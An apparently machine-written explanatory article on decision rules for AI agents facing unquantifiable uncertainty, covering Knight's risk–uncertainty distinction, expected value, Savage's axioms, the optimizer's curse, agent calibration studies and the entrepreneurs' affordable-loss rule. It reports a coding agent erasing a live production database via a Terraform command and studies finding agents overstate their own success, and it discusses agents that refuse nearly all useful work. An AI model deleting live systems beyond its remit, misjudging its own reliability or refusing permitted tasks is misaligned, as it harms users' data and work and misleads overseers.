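# Bounded-downside decision rules for AI agents facing uncertainty they cannot quantify

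## Acting without reliable probabilities

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing one of the available actions. The rule most textbooks teach, predict-then-optimise, is to estimate how likely each outcome is and what it would be worth, then take the action with the best average result. This works well where the estimates are good. A bounded-downside rule instead limits how much the decision-maker can lose, whatever the chances turn out to be. Researchers in entrepreneurship, control engineering and AI safety have each developed rules of this sort.

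AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by acting on computer systems as well as answering questions, often have to act when nobody can say how likely a bad outcome is. An agent may then do something ruinous, or it may refuse to do almost anything. The choice of decision rule matters because the rule needs to prevent ruinous actions without making the agent refuse most tasks.

### Risk, uncertainty and outcomes nobody has listed

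The usual starting point is the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which sorts probability judgments by their basis. Some probabilities follow from the make-up of the thing itself. A fair die has six like faces, so the chance of a six is one in six. Other probabilities come from records. No one can deduce the chance that a given building will burn down, but an insurer can count the fires among many similar buildings. Knight used the term "estimates" for judgments that have neither basis. His example is a manufacturer who is considering a large commitment to expand the works. The manufacturer calculates what can be calculated and then makes a judgment, but there are too few comparable cases to show how often such judgments are wrong.

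Knight used "risk" for cases where the chances can be measured and "uncertainty" for the rest. A business that knows its chances can pool many ventures and treat the losses as a regular cost, but only if it has a group of similar cases to pool. He conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in a single case taken alone, because they express their guess as odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. He added that sensible people hardly ever take a case alone, and the only exception he allowed was a decision that stakes a whole fortune or a life. Bounded-downside rules exist for such decisions, because a total loss leaves no later gains to offset it.

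Scholars still dispute what Knight meant by uncertainty. In *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) examine his drafts, letters and class notes, and conclude that his familiar distinction between risk and uncertainty was only a labelling device, which tells the reader what uncertainty is not. On their reading, true uncertainty concerns what is possible at all. The future is partly open and people's choices keep changing what can happen, so nobody can list every possible outcome. More data would solve this only if the future were fixed and people were merely ignorant of it.

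Knight's text also allows a narrower reading. His stated "practical difference" is about unknown chances, and he mentions events that no one expected only as an extra factor, "for completeness". Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes the narrower view that people facing Knightian uncertainty can name the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. He uses "ignorance" for cases where they cannot name the outcomes. He also describes a middle ground, bounded uncertainty, where an analyst can defend a probability range, such as between 10% and 20%, but nothing more precise.

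An agent may know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, know the outcomes but not their probabilities, or not even know all the outcomes. The first situation is risk. The other two are both unquantifiable uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, whichever of them Knight had in mind, because in neither does the agent have good grounds to assign probabilities. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) lists "hard uncertainty", "unknown unknowns", "black swans" and "radical uncertainty" as terms with roughly the same meaning. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for probabilities that are unknown but knowable, and reserves "uncertainty" for settings where even the future states and consequences cannot be known.

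Some economists deny that unquantifiable uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein grants that choices reveal probabilities, but points out that the same is true of his two Labradors when they react to cars and strangers, and the dogs still face uncertainty. A probability inferred from behaviour need not rest on any evidence about the world. Savage also gives Friedman less support than Friedman suggests. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds, meaning problems whose states and consequences the decision-maker can list in full. Still, Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that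 officials can usually defend some range.

### Why AI agents meet the harder kinds

Definitions of "AI agent" vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used systems and required four properties of each. The system works with little human oversight. It pursues high-level goals by breaking them into steps. It changes its surroundings through tools, which in practice means that it has write access to a computer. And it can handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks. (Words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation in their usage and imply nothing about intentions or consciousness. The same goes for them here.)

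The last of these properties makes probabilities hardest to justify. An under-specified instruction leaves open what would count as a loss, and a new task in an unfamiliar company has few precedents to tabulate. Sunstein's reasons why probabilities may be unavailable also apply, since the event may be novel or a system may have too many interacting parts for anyone to foresee how they will combine.

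Much of an agent's work still involves risk that can be measured. Copies of one model rename files and run tests many times, and anyone with access to the logs can count the failures. But failure counts for routine steps are little help in predicting failures on unusual ones, and outsiders seldom see even the routine counts. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of their 30 systems.

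The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete, which is a separate difficulty from not knowing their probabilities. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, but not how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, analysts cannot even list the relevant events. It proposes that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios for insurance underwriters to quantify. The paper is about large-scale harm, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon, so its argument applies only by analogy to an agent tidying up files.

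One accident suggests that the analogy is fair. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Instead of cleaning up duplicates, it erased a live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev's own account on the blog alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, traces the loss to a command that the agent ran in Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that he teaches Terraform and that his first mistake was to let two projects share infrastructure to save money. An agent that has recorded its target as a duplicate leaves the loss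 of the live site off its list of possible outcomes, rather than listing it with an unknown probability.

Such mistakes by an agent also last longer than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer with nothing changed outside the conversation, whereas an agent's wrong action may be impossible to reverse and may limit the corrections available at every later step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, makes the same point about filters, which can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but cannot undo an agent's deletion of a file.

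### Catastrophe and paralysis

A catastrophic action is one whose possible loss is too large to recover from or compensate for. Grigorev restored his data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, so his loss was alarming but not catastrophic. If no copy had survived, the same command might have met the definition.

An agent is paralyzed when its rule makes it refuse nearly every useful action. This is also a failure, though a less visible one. The work does not get done, and an owner who gets only refusals has good reason to loosen the rule or switch to a less careful agent. Waiting for better information does not solve the problem. Sunstein quotes US government guidance on regulation, in force until 2023, which allowed officials to defer a decision for lack of data but warned that delay has its own costs. He adds that the missing information is usually what officials would need to work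 out those costs.

Forbidding every action that could lead to an unrecoverable loss tends to paralyze an agent that cannot estimate probabilities. If it knew the probabilities, it could ignore losses too unlikely to matter. Without them, it has no way to exclude far-fetched losses, and almost any change to a working computer system could conceivably end in disaster. Deleting a file that nobody has opened in years might destroy the only copy of a contract, and a seemingly harmless restart might wipe a key that existed only in memory. The rule would therefore forbid almost every change. Sunstein gives a similar example from public policy, in which a government determined to remove every worst case of a pandemic might have to keep people at home "today, tomorrow and the day after".

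Telling the agent to ignore unrealistic disasters would let it work again, but it would have to decide which disasters are unrealistic. That is a judgment about probability, as Sunstein remarks of a similar proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, and the agent can't make such judgments reliably. If it wrongly dismisses a real danger, it will go ahead with the catastrophic action. Having it dismiss fewer disasters would reduce this risk but bring back the refusals. A better rule would have to rely on something other than probabilities, such as the size of the possible losses, how easily the agent can undo a step, or what people ordinarily do in the same situation.

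### The storage problem

A small decision problem makes the rules easier to compare. A company gives an agent access to its cloud storage and tells it to cut storage costs. The agent finds a large store of data that nobody has opened for years. Its label is uninformative, and the person who created it has left the company. Somebody may need the data one day. The agent can delete it, archive it (move it to cheaper storage from which retrieval is slow and costs money), or do nothing. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, relative to doing nothing.

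| Action | Nobody needs the data | Somebody needs the data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +100 | −10,000 |
| Archive | +60 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The $10 million loss represents a loss the company would not recover from. The zeros in the bottom row mean that doing nothing, the null action, is perfectly safe. This is a simplification, since a neglected system can fail too. The table also omits a fourth option, asking the data's owner.

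If the company had records of thousands of similar stores and how many were later needed, the agent would face risk. The company has no such records, so the agent knows the two columns but not their probabilities. The list would have a gap if it left out a third column, such as one in which a live service still reads the files. In that case, archiving could turn out much worse than the −20 listed, because moving the files might break the service.

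Discussions of such a table often use four terms. The expected value of an action is its average payoff, weighted by probability: for an action *a*, the sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*) over all possible situations *s*, where *p* is the probability and *v* the payoff. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the decision-maker. It need not be proportional to money, since a loss that closes the company may be far more than a thousand times as bad as a loss a thousandth its size. Regret is the payoff the best choice would have brought minus the payoff the agent got, so an agent that does nothing when nobody needs the data has a regret of 100. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to a possibility before it sees any evidence.

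The difficulty lies in choosing priors. An old rule, the principle of insufficient reason, assigns every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. Applied to the table, it gives each column a probability of one half. But splitting "somebody needs the data" into the lawyers, the engineers and the customers raises the probability that the data is needed to three quarters, although nobody has learned anything new. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

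*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives an example of how an agent can act without a prior. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before every turn. A classical Bayesian agent needs a definite prior, so it cannot act on the ranges alone. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the ranges as an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions it considers possible without assigning them relative weights. It chooses the machine with the better worst case, which is the second, because its lowest possible probability is 0.4 rather than 0.3. It stays with that machine even if the first keeps paying more, which is correct if past turns reveal nothing about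 the next one but wasteful if the mechanism is actually steady.

What an agent needs to know depends on its decision rule. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that an agent interested only in the average result needs the whole probability distribution over the possible situations, while a risk-averse agent can do just as well with a set of possible situations and a worst-case rule. Practitioners often manage with less information. Gutfraind gathered more than 110 strategies from fields such as engineering and military planning, including backup layers and parts designed to fail first. Many of these strategies require no precise forecast.

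The candidate rules for the storage problem differ in the same way. Predict-then-optimise needs probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected value. Under the affordable-loss rule, which comes from the study of entrepreneurs, an agent does not forecast the return and commits no more than its loss budget, the amount its owner is able and willing to lose. A satisficing agent accepts an option that reaches its target, called the aspiration level, instead of looking for the best one. Maximin picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and its refinements apply the same test across an ambiguity set. Mild optimisation keeps the agent near a base distribution, a spread of ordinary actions that people trust to be mostly safe. It does this because maximising a proxy score, the measurable stand-in for what people really want, may be dangerous. In the storage problem,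 the proxy score is the money saved.

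## The case for predicting and then optimising

In the storage problem, an agent that follows predict-then-optimise first estimates the chance that somebody needs the data. Suppose its estimate is 0.1%. In thousands of dollars, the expected value of deleting is then 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9, and that of archiving is 0.999 × 60 − 0.001 × 20 ≈ 59.9. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent deletes the data.

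This may look reckless, since the company has no records to support the 0.1%. Defenders of the rule reply, in line with Friedman's argument, that the other choices also imply a number. Deleting has the best average payoff if the chance is below about 0.4%, archiving if it is between 0.4% and 75%, and doing nothing if it is higher. An agent that archives therefore acts as if the chance were in the middle range. The agent may as well state its estimate, so that the company can question it.

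An explicit probability also lets the agent learn from new evidence. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that a file store is needed, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds that the files are temporary copies, which is 50 times as common among unneeded stores as among needed ones. Dividing the odds by 50, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 1 to 450, or about 0.2%, and deleting becomes the better choice. The agent can also calculate how much to spend on finding out whether the store is needed. At an estimate of 0.1%, knowing for certain would raise the expected payoff from $89,900 to $99,900, so it should spend up to $10,000.

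Fixed precautions, by contrast, have drawbacks that people stop noticing. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) distinguish decisions, which respond to a prediction, from rules, under which an organisation always takes the same action. In one of their examples, airline passengers arrive early because they cannot predict queues, and comfortable terminals with shops make the wait bearable enough that few people think of it as a loss. A rule of always archiving would likewise cost the company $40,000 every time nobody needed the data. However, in their model, rules keep much of their appeal even as predictions improve if one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, and the storage problem closely fits that case.

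### Savage's theorem

The formal defence of expected value is a theorem in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started with states (the ways the world might be), consequences, and acts, but no probabilities. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the storage table is an act. He then proposed seven axioms about how a reasonable person ranks acts.

The first axiom requires that the person can compare any two acts, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires that the ranking of two acts depend only on the states where their consequences differ. Other axioms keep tastes separate from beliefs, so that a consequence is equally attractive in every state and changing the prize doesn't change which event a person would rather bet on. The rest are more technical, and one of them requires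 that the person can divide the states as finely as needed, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility. The person prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states *s* is larger than the same sum for *g*, where *P* is a probability distribution and *u* is a utility function. Only one *P* fits the person's preferences, and *u* is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

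The theorem guarantees that the probabilities are consistent, which is much weaker than being accurate. An agent that is sure nobody ever needs old data can satisfy all seven axioms and still destroy the company's records. The theorem also needs a full list of states, which is why Savage confined it to small worlds.

### Sure losses

The standard argument for obeying the axioms is that somebody could take money with certainty from an agent that violates them. Suppose an agent prefers archiving to deleting, deleting to doing nothing, and doing nothing to archiving. If it will pay a dollar to swap an option for one it prefers, three swaps return it to where it began, three dollars poorer.

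Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti applied similar reasoning to probabilities in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose an agent will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if somebody needs the data, and $80 for one worth $100 if nobody does. If it buys both, it spends $110 and collects $100, so it loses $10 either way. An agent can avoid such guaranteed losses only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

This argument does not show that the agent needs a single probability, though. An agent that considers any probability from 10% to 20% possible can buy the first ticket only at $10 or less, sell it only at $20 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can guarantee a profit against it in this way.

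A sequence of choices can still leave such an agent worse off. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in unknown proportion. An agent that judges bets by their worst case prefers $100 on red to $100 on black, because there may be no black balls. It also prefers $100 on "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, to $100 on "red or yellow", which may cover only 30. The second pair of bets just adds yellow to each bet in the first, so reversing the preference violates the sure-thing principle.

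Suppose the agent holds the bet on red or yellow and pays a trader $1 to exchange it for the bet on black or yellow. Somebody then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent collects $100, as it would have with its original bet. If it is not, the agent is left with a bet on black, prefers a bet on red, and pays another $1 to switch. It ends up with the payoff of its original bet, minus $1 if the ball is yellow and $2 if it is not.

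Critics answer that a sensible agent would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first, or would make a plan at the start and keep to it. The trap works only if the agent treats each trade in isolation and somebody sets out to exploit it. Both conditions are plausible for AI agents, which may keep little memory between tasks and which strangers can often probe many times. Even so, the argument concerns small, certain losses and has little bearing on whether an agent with a badly wrong estimate will cause a large one.

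### Caution through a large penalty

The company can make predict-then-optimise cautious by recording a disaster in the payoffs as worse than its cost in dollars. A concave utility function, which gives each extra dollar less weight than the last, does this systematically. If closing the company is ten times as bad as its entry in the table, the entry for deleting needed data becomes −100,000. At a 0.1% chance that the data is needed, deleting is now worth −0.1 and archiving is still worth 59.9, so the agent archives.

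The penalty has to include the future income that a ruined company would lose. Repeating a small risk many times also makes ruin likely. If an agent deletes a thousand stores, and each deletion has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the company, the chance of at least one ruinous loss is about 63%.

An infinite penalty would rule out every action that could conceivably end in disaster, and so bring back paralysis. Savage's axioms imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit, which excludes infinite penalties.

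The company therefore has to choose a finite penalty, and its choice determines how accurate the estimate must be. For a penalty of *L*, the agent switches from deleting to archiving when the chance reaches 40 / (*L* + 20), which is about 0.4% for the original penalty and about 0.04% for the heavier one. At the original penalty, the agent deletes the data if it estimates the chance at 0.3% and archives it if it estimates 0.5%, so an error of 0.2 percentage points can determine whether the data survives.

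Errors very close to the threshold do little harm on average, because the two actions are worth nearly the same there. An estimate of 0.1% when the true chance is 5% is much more harmful, because deleting is then worth −405 and archiving +56. Records could rule this out, but the company would have to see about 750 comparable stores, none of them ever needed, to exclude a chance as high as 0.4% with 95% confidence. With the heavier penalty, it would have to see about 7,500. A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious at any given estimate, but it also makes the decision depend on smaller probabilities, which are harder to estimate.

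### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can mislead even when they are right on average. Suppose an agent compares three clean-up plans, each truly worth 60, and estimates their values at 42, 61 and 77. The estimates average 60, but the agent picks the third plan, expects 77 and gets 60. By choosing the highest estimate, it has picked the plan it overestimated most.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, or 17 if the standard deviation is 20. The average overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, but more slowly than they first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for true values one standard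 deviation apart, and found that the agent picks the best option 73% of the time in that case.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of value and need not mean a bad decision. This holds if all the estimates are equally noisy, because correcting them would not change their ranking. It can fail if some are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes. The estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as the rest, though both halves were equally good on average. Picking the programme with the highest estimate meant choosing a noisy one 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and excluding all the noisy programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

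In the storage problem, a small error in the estimated chance that somebody needs the data affects the value of deleting far more than the value of archiving. As that chance rises from zero to 1%, the value of archiving falls from 60 to 59.2, while the value of deleting falls from 100 to −1. An agent that reviews many stores and deletes wherever deletion looks best will therefore tend to delete stores whose risk it has underestimated.

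Bayesians reply that each estimate should be shrunk towards a prior before the options are compared. If *y* is the estimate and μ the average value of comparable options, the corrected estimate is μ + *b*(*y* − μ), where *b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²), τ is the spread of the true values and *s* is the typical size of the error. In titotal's simulation, *b* is 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme has to score four times as high to compete. With this correction, picking the highest estimate did better than either of the simpler strategies. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated search for better AI prompts, applies the same formula because its uncorrected gain of 29.4% is biased upwards.

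The correction depends on knowing μ, τ and *s*, and titotal points out that nobody observes true values directly. Where good records exist to estimate them, there was little uncertainty to begin with. A wrong prior can also do damage. Suppose an inspection suggests a 2% chance that somebody needs the data, and that this happens to be right. If the agent's prior is 0.1%, and it trusts the inspection so little that *b* is 0.1, shrinkage brings its estimate down to 0.29%. That is below the threshold, so the agent deletes the data despite a correct warning. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), which draws on large online experiments at Meta, notes that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so when the same data are used to select the winner. The paper's method reduces this sensitivity by adjusting the shrinkage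 to each experiment.

### Training the predictor on the decision

Another repair changes how the predictor learns. Developers usually train predictors to make small errors, but the size of an error is a poor guide to how much the agent loses by acting on it. If the true chance is 50% and the agent estimates 10%, it archives anyway and loses nothing. If the true chance is 1% and it estimates 0.1%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the agent deletes and loses about 60 in expected value. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes the general point that large errors may leave a decision unchanged, while small ones near a decision boundary can cause large losses.

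Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions. For each past case, the training loss is the regret of acting on the prediction, which is the cost of the decision the prediction led to minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. This is written *c*·*w*\*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*\*(*c*), where *c* is the true costs, *ĉ* is the predicted costs, and *w*\* is the best decision for a given set of costs.

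*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two roads. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number *x*. A driver should switch roads at about *x* = 1. The line that fits the cost data best puts the switch at *x* = 4, while a line with a clearly worse fit puts it in the right place. Experiments have found the same pattern. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), models trained for accuracy nearly always made better predictions but worse decisions than decision-focused models. On one task, a decision-focused network scored about 2.7 times as high as the same network trained for accuracy.

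The method still learns from past cases, which limits its use for an agent facing uncertainty it cannot quantify. If nobody needed any of the stores in the training data, deleting has zero regret in every case, and training will favour a predictor that always leads to deletion. Liu adds that the approach helps most when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved trend. When the form is right, it can learn more slowly than ordinary training, because looking only at decisions discards much of the information in the data.

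Decision-focused learning also performs badly when conditions differ from the training data. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) tested models trained to find short routes by swapping the start and destination. Existing decision-focused methods deteriorated dramatically, and ordinary training on squared error held up best. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, also report a significant drop under changed conditions. They propose training the predictor against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. This adds a worst-case rule to predict-then-optimise, and makes the predictor's performance depend heavily on which distributions the designer includes.

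### How well agents predict their own results

For an AI agent, the estimate often comes from a language model predicting its own chance of success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, in 70% of the cases where it gives itself a 70% chance. Recent experiments have mostly found that agents are far too confident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them to estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for the GPT model it only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. A simple statistical recalibration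 worked much better for that model, which suggests that records of past results can correct some of the overconfidence.

The pattern has persisted in some later models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before they started. All were overconfident, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and by 38 to 41 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Expected-value calculations need probabilities, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such estimates are useful for ranking cases but cannot serve as probabilities without recalibration.

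In one experiment, language models optimised reasonably well but predicted poorly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the work, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, which made their choices worse. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned from failures to accept fewer contracts and earned more, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed.

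Training can improve the predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. The training reward included the term 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent maximises this term on average by stating the true probability of success. The mean gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one, which is closer to what an agent needs to know when it is about to make a mistake.

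All of these experiments measure ordinary success and failure, which are common enough to count. The storage problem depends on whether a chance is 0.1% or 0.5%, and nobody can check calibration at that level without hundreds or thousands of comparable cases. An agent may also cause the disaster by cutting storage costs as instructed. That would still count as completing the task, so even a well-calibrated estimate of success would not reveal the risk.

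### Whether better prediction shrinks the uncertainty

If AI systems keep getting better at prediction, much of what now looks like unquantifiable uncertainty might turn into ordinary risk. Management scholars have debated this in the case of entrepreneurs. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue that there are limits. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems: actor ignorance (roughly, what the decision-maker does not know), practical indeterminism (events have not yet settled the outcome), agentic novelty (people come up with new things) and competitive recursion (rivals react to one another). They argue that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut lets a system compute the outcome ahead of events.

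Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied with a commentary, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. As the title indicates, they treat AI as a reason to reconsider the concept of Knightian uncertainty, whereas Townsend and his co-authors use the concept to mark the limits of AI. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh take the more practical view that AI can support human decision-makers by helping them scan their surroundings, model scenarios and find options they would have missed.

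Better prediction can reduce ignorance. An agent that reads the files, old emails and contracts may discover whose data it has found, and its estimate will then be more reliable. But it cannot find a record of a lawsuit that nobody has yet thought of filing. People also respond to predictions. If staff learn that agents delete files nobody opens, they may start opening old files to protect them, which will change the link between whether a file is opened and whether it is needed.

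More experience may not close the gap either. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model in which firms leave their strategy to AI agents that choose from an enormous number of options. The agents learn to predict the results of their own choices almost perfectly. But they see results only for the options they try, so an early misjudgment can leave better ones untested indefinitely. A catastrophic action is also likely to be untried, so the agent's near-perfect prediction record would not include it.

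## Affordable loss: the entrepreneurs' rule

The founder of a new company similarly can't look up the success rate of a product that doesn't exist yet, and a forecast of its sales is mostly guesswork. Some founders instead decide how much they can stand to lose, without estimating how much they might gain.

Saras Sarasvathy, who studies entrepreneurship at the University of Virginia, made this habit part of a theory she called effectuation. Most business teaching takes what she calls a causal approach, in which founders choose a goal, predict its return, then gather the money and people it needs. Effectual founders instead start with their own skills, knowledge, contacts and savings, and ask what they could make of them. They bring in partners who are ready to commit something and who help decide what the venture becomes. They look for ways to use surprises, and they try to influence events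 instead of forecasting them. They also follow the affordable-loss rule, risking only what they can afford to lose. Lew and Smith, in *Affordable loss heuristic*, argue that researchers should study this rule separately from the rest of effectuation, because founders apply it to many kinds of investment decisions and combine it with ordinary planning.

Sarasvathy's teaching note *The Affordable Loss Principle* (2006) gives the standard illustration. A man is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to start a company. Reasoning causally, he estimates that the venture needs $2 million and will break even in two years. He has $250,000, so he must raise $1.75 million before he can begin, and he will give up two years' salary. Reasoning effectually, he decides he can afford to spend two years and his $250,000 on trying to be his own boss. In the worst case, he loses the money and goes back to the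 job market. He then designs a venture that fits within those limits. Other people may eventually contribute the $1.75 million, or the company may turn into one that never needs it.

The effectual plan depends mainly on the entrepreneur's own finances and wishes, which he knows much better than the facts about customers and competitors behind the causal plan, which he can only estimate. But Sarasvathy adds that he has to be willing to change the venture to suit his means. If he insists on a project that cannot start for less than $2 million, following the rule means staying in his job.

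### Setting the limit

In *Affordable Loss*, Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2009) break the rule into steps simple enough to teach. The founder first works out what he can lose, such as a windfall or savings set aside for a business. He then decides how much of it he is willing to lose on this project, perhaps half, so that he can try again if the first attempt fails. He goes ahead only if the attempt would be worth making even if he lost the whole stake, so it must offer something besides money, such as independence. After that, he keeps looking for ways to spend less, ideally almost nothing.

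A founder's ability to bear a loss is separate from his willingness to bear it. Martina (2020), in *Toward a theory of affordable loss*, a study of seven ventures on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, treats ability as a fact about the founder that doesn't depend on the opportunity. Ability determines which ventures he can pursue, while willingness varies with the opportunity and determines how much he puts into it. In Martina's model, the founder's dislike of losses links the two by shifting his attention from what he has to what he would give up.

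Neither amount is as objective as a bank balance. People tend to sort their money into mental accounts, and they gamble more readily with an inheritance than with the same sum saved from wages. Dew and colleagues mention Fred Smith, who started FedEx with a $2 million inheritance and $2 million of his sister's money. They also predict that founders will accept larger losses when they use a credit card, because the payment feels remote from the decision, and when they invest time instead of money. They do not test these hypotheses. If they are right, easy borrowing can raise a founder's limit when he most needs it to restrain him.

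The owner of an AI agent can avoid some of this by writing the loss budget down as a number, but still has to decide what counts as a loss. Lew and Smith want measures of affordable loss to include time and reputation as well as money. An agent with a purely financial budget could damage a company's reputation without appearing to spend anything.

The limit also sets a stopping point. Investors who focus on a hoped-for return often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Dew and colleagues expect founders who use affordable loss to be less prone to it, since they have decided beforehand to quit once the stake is gone. They would also accept a firm commitment to reconsider at that point, although it gives much weaker protection.

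Their main example shows how easily an entrepreneur can abandon the commitment to stop. In 1970 Tom Fatjo, a Houston accountant, borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck. For more than a year he collected his neighbours' garbage from four in the morning before going to the office. He eventually left accounting and founded Browning-Ferris, which grew into a billion-dollar waste company. His autobiography describes a night of panic that ended when he remembered his vow to succeed, "Whatever it takes!" Sarasvathy interprets this as Fatjo accepting the worst case. Taken literally, though, the vow sets no limit on what he would lose, and Dew and colleagues acknowledge that such intensity can lead to financial ruin unless a commitment to stop restrains it.

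### Decision trees, staged investment and maximin

The man with the $250,000 could compare average outcomes using an expected-value calculation, usually drawn as a decision tree. In Sarasvathy's notation, he should then leave his job only if *pR* − *qI* > *S*. Here *p* is the chance of success, *R* the return if he succeeds, *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of failure, *I* the investment he loses if he fails, and *S* the present value of the income from his job. If *S* is $300,000 and success would bring $3 million, he should start the company if his chance of success is above about 17%. The threshold rises to 44% if success would bring only $1 million, and he has no good way to find out either the return or his chance of success.

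The affordable-loss test is *I* ≤ *B*, where *B* is the most the entrepreneur is able and willing to lose. It doesn't use *p* or *R*. Sarasvathy notes that he can also use both tests, by capping *I* before calculating the expected value.

Sarasvathy also objects that the tree's branches are fixed and separate. A founder and his partners can change both the chance of success and the return through their own efforts, and the founder can be on two branches at once, as Fatjo was for a year. The tree also leaves out the value the founder may forgo by staying in his job, which Sarasvathy argues could be arbitrarily high under Knightian uncertainty. Anyone could use that argument to justify any venture. It is acceptable here only because the founder has already capped what he can lose.

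Staged investment resembles affordable loss more closely. Under real options reasoning, which managers adapted from finance, a founder divides an investment into stages and may abandon the project at the end of each. He might spend $50,000, look at the first sales, and only then decide whether to spend another $50,000. If the project fails early, he loses only the first amount. But a real options analysis values the right to continue, so he must estimate what later stages will be worth to choose the amounts, whereas affordable loss requires only the size of the stake. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, two management scholars whom Sarasvathy quotes, also object that the theory treats an investment as giving access to a fixed set of opportunities. Firms often discover or create new ones after they have invested.

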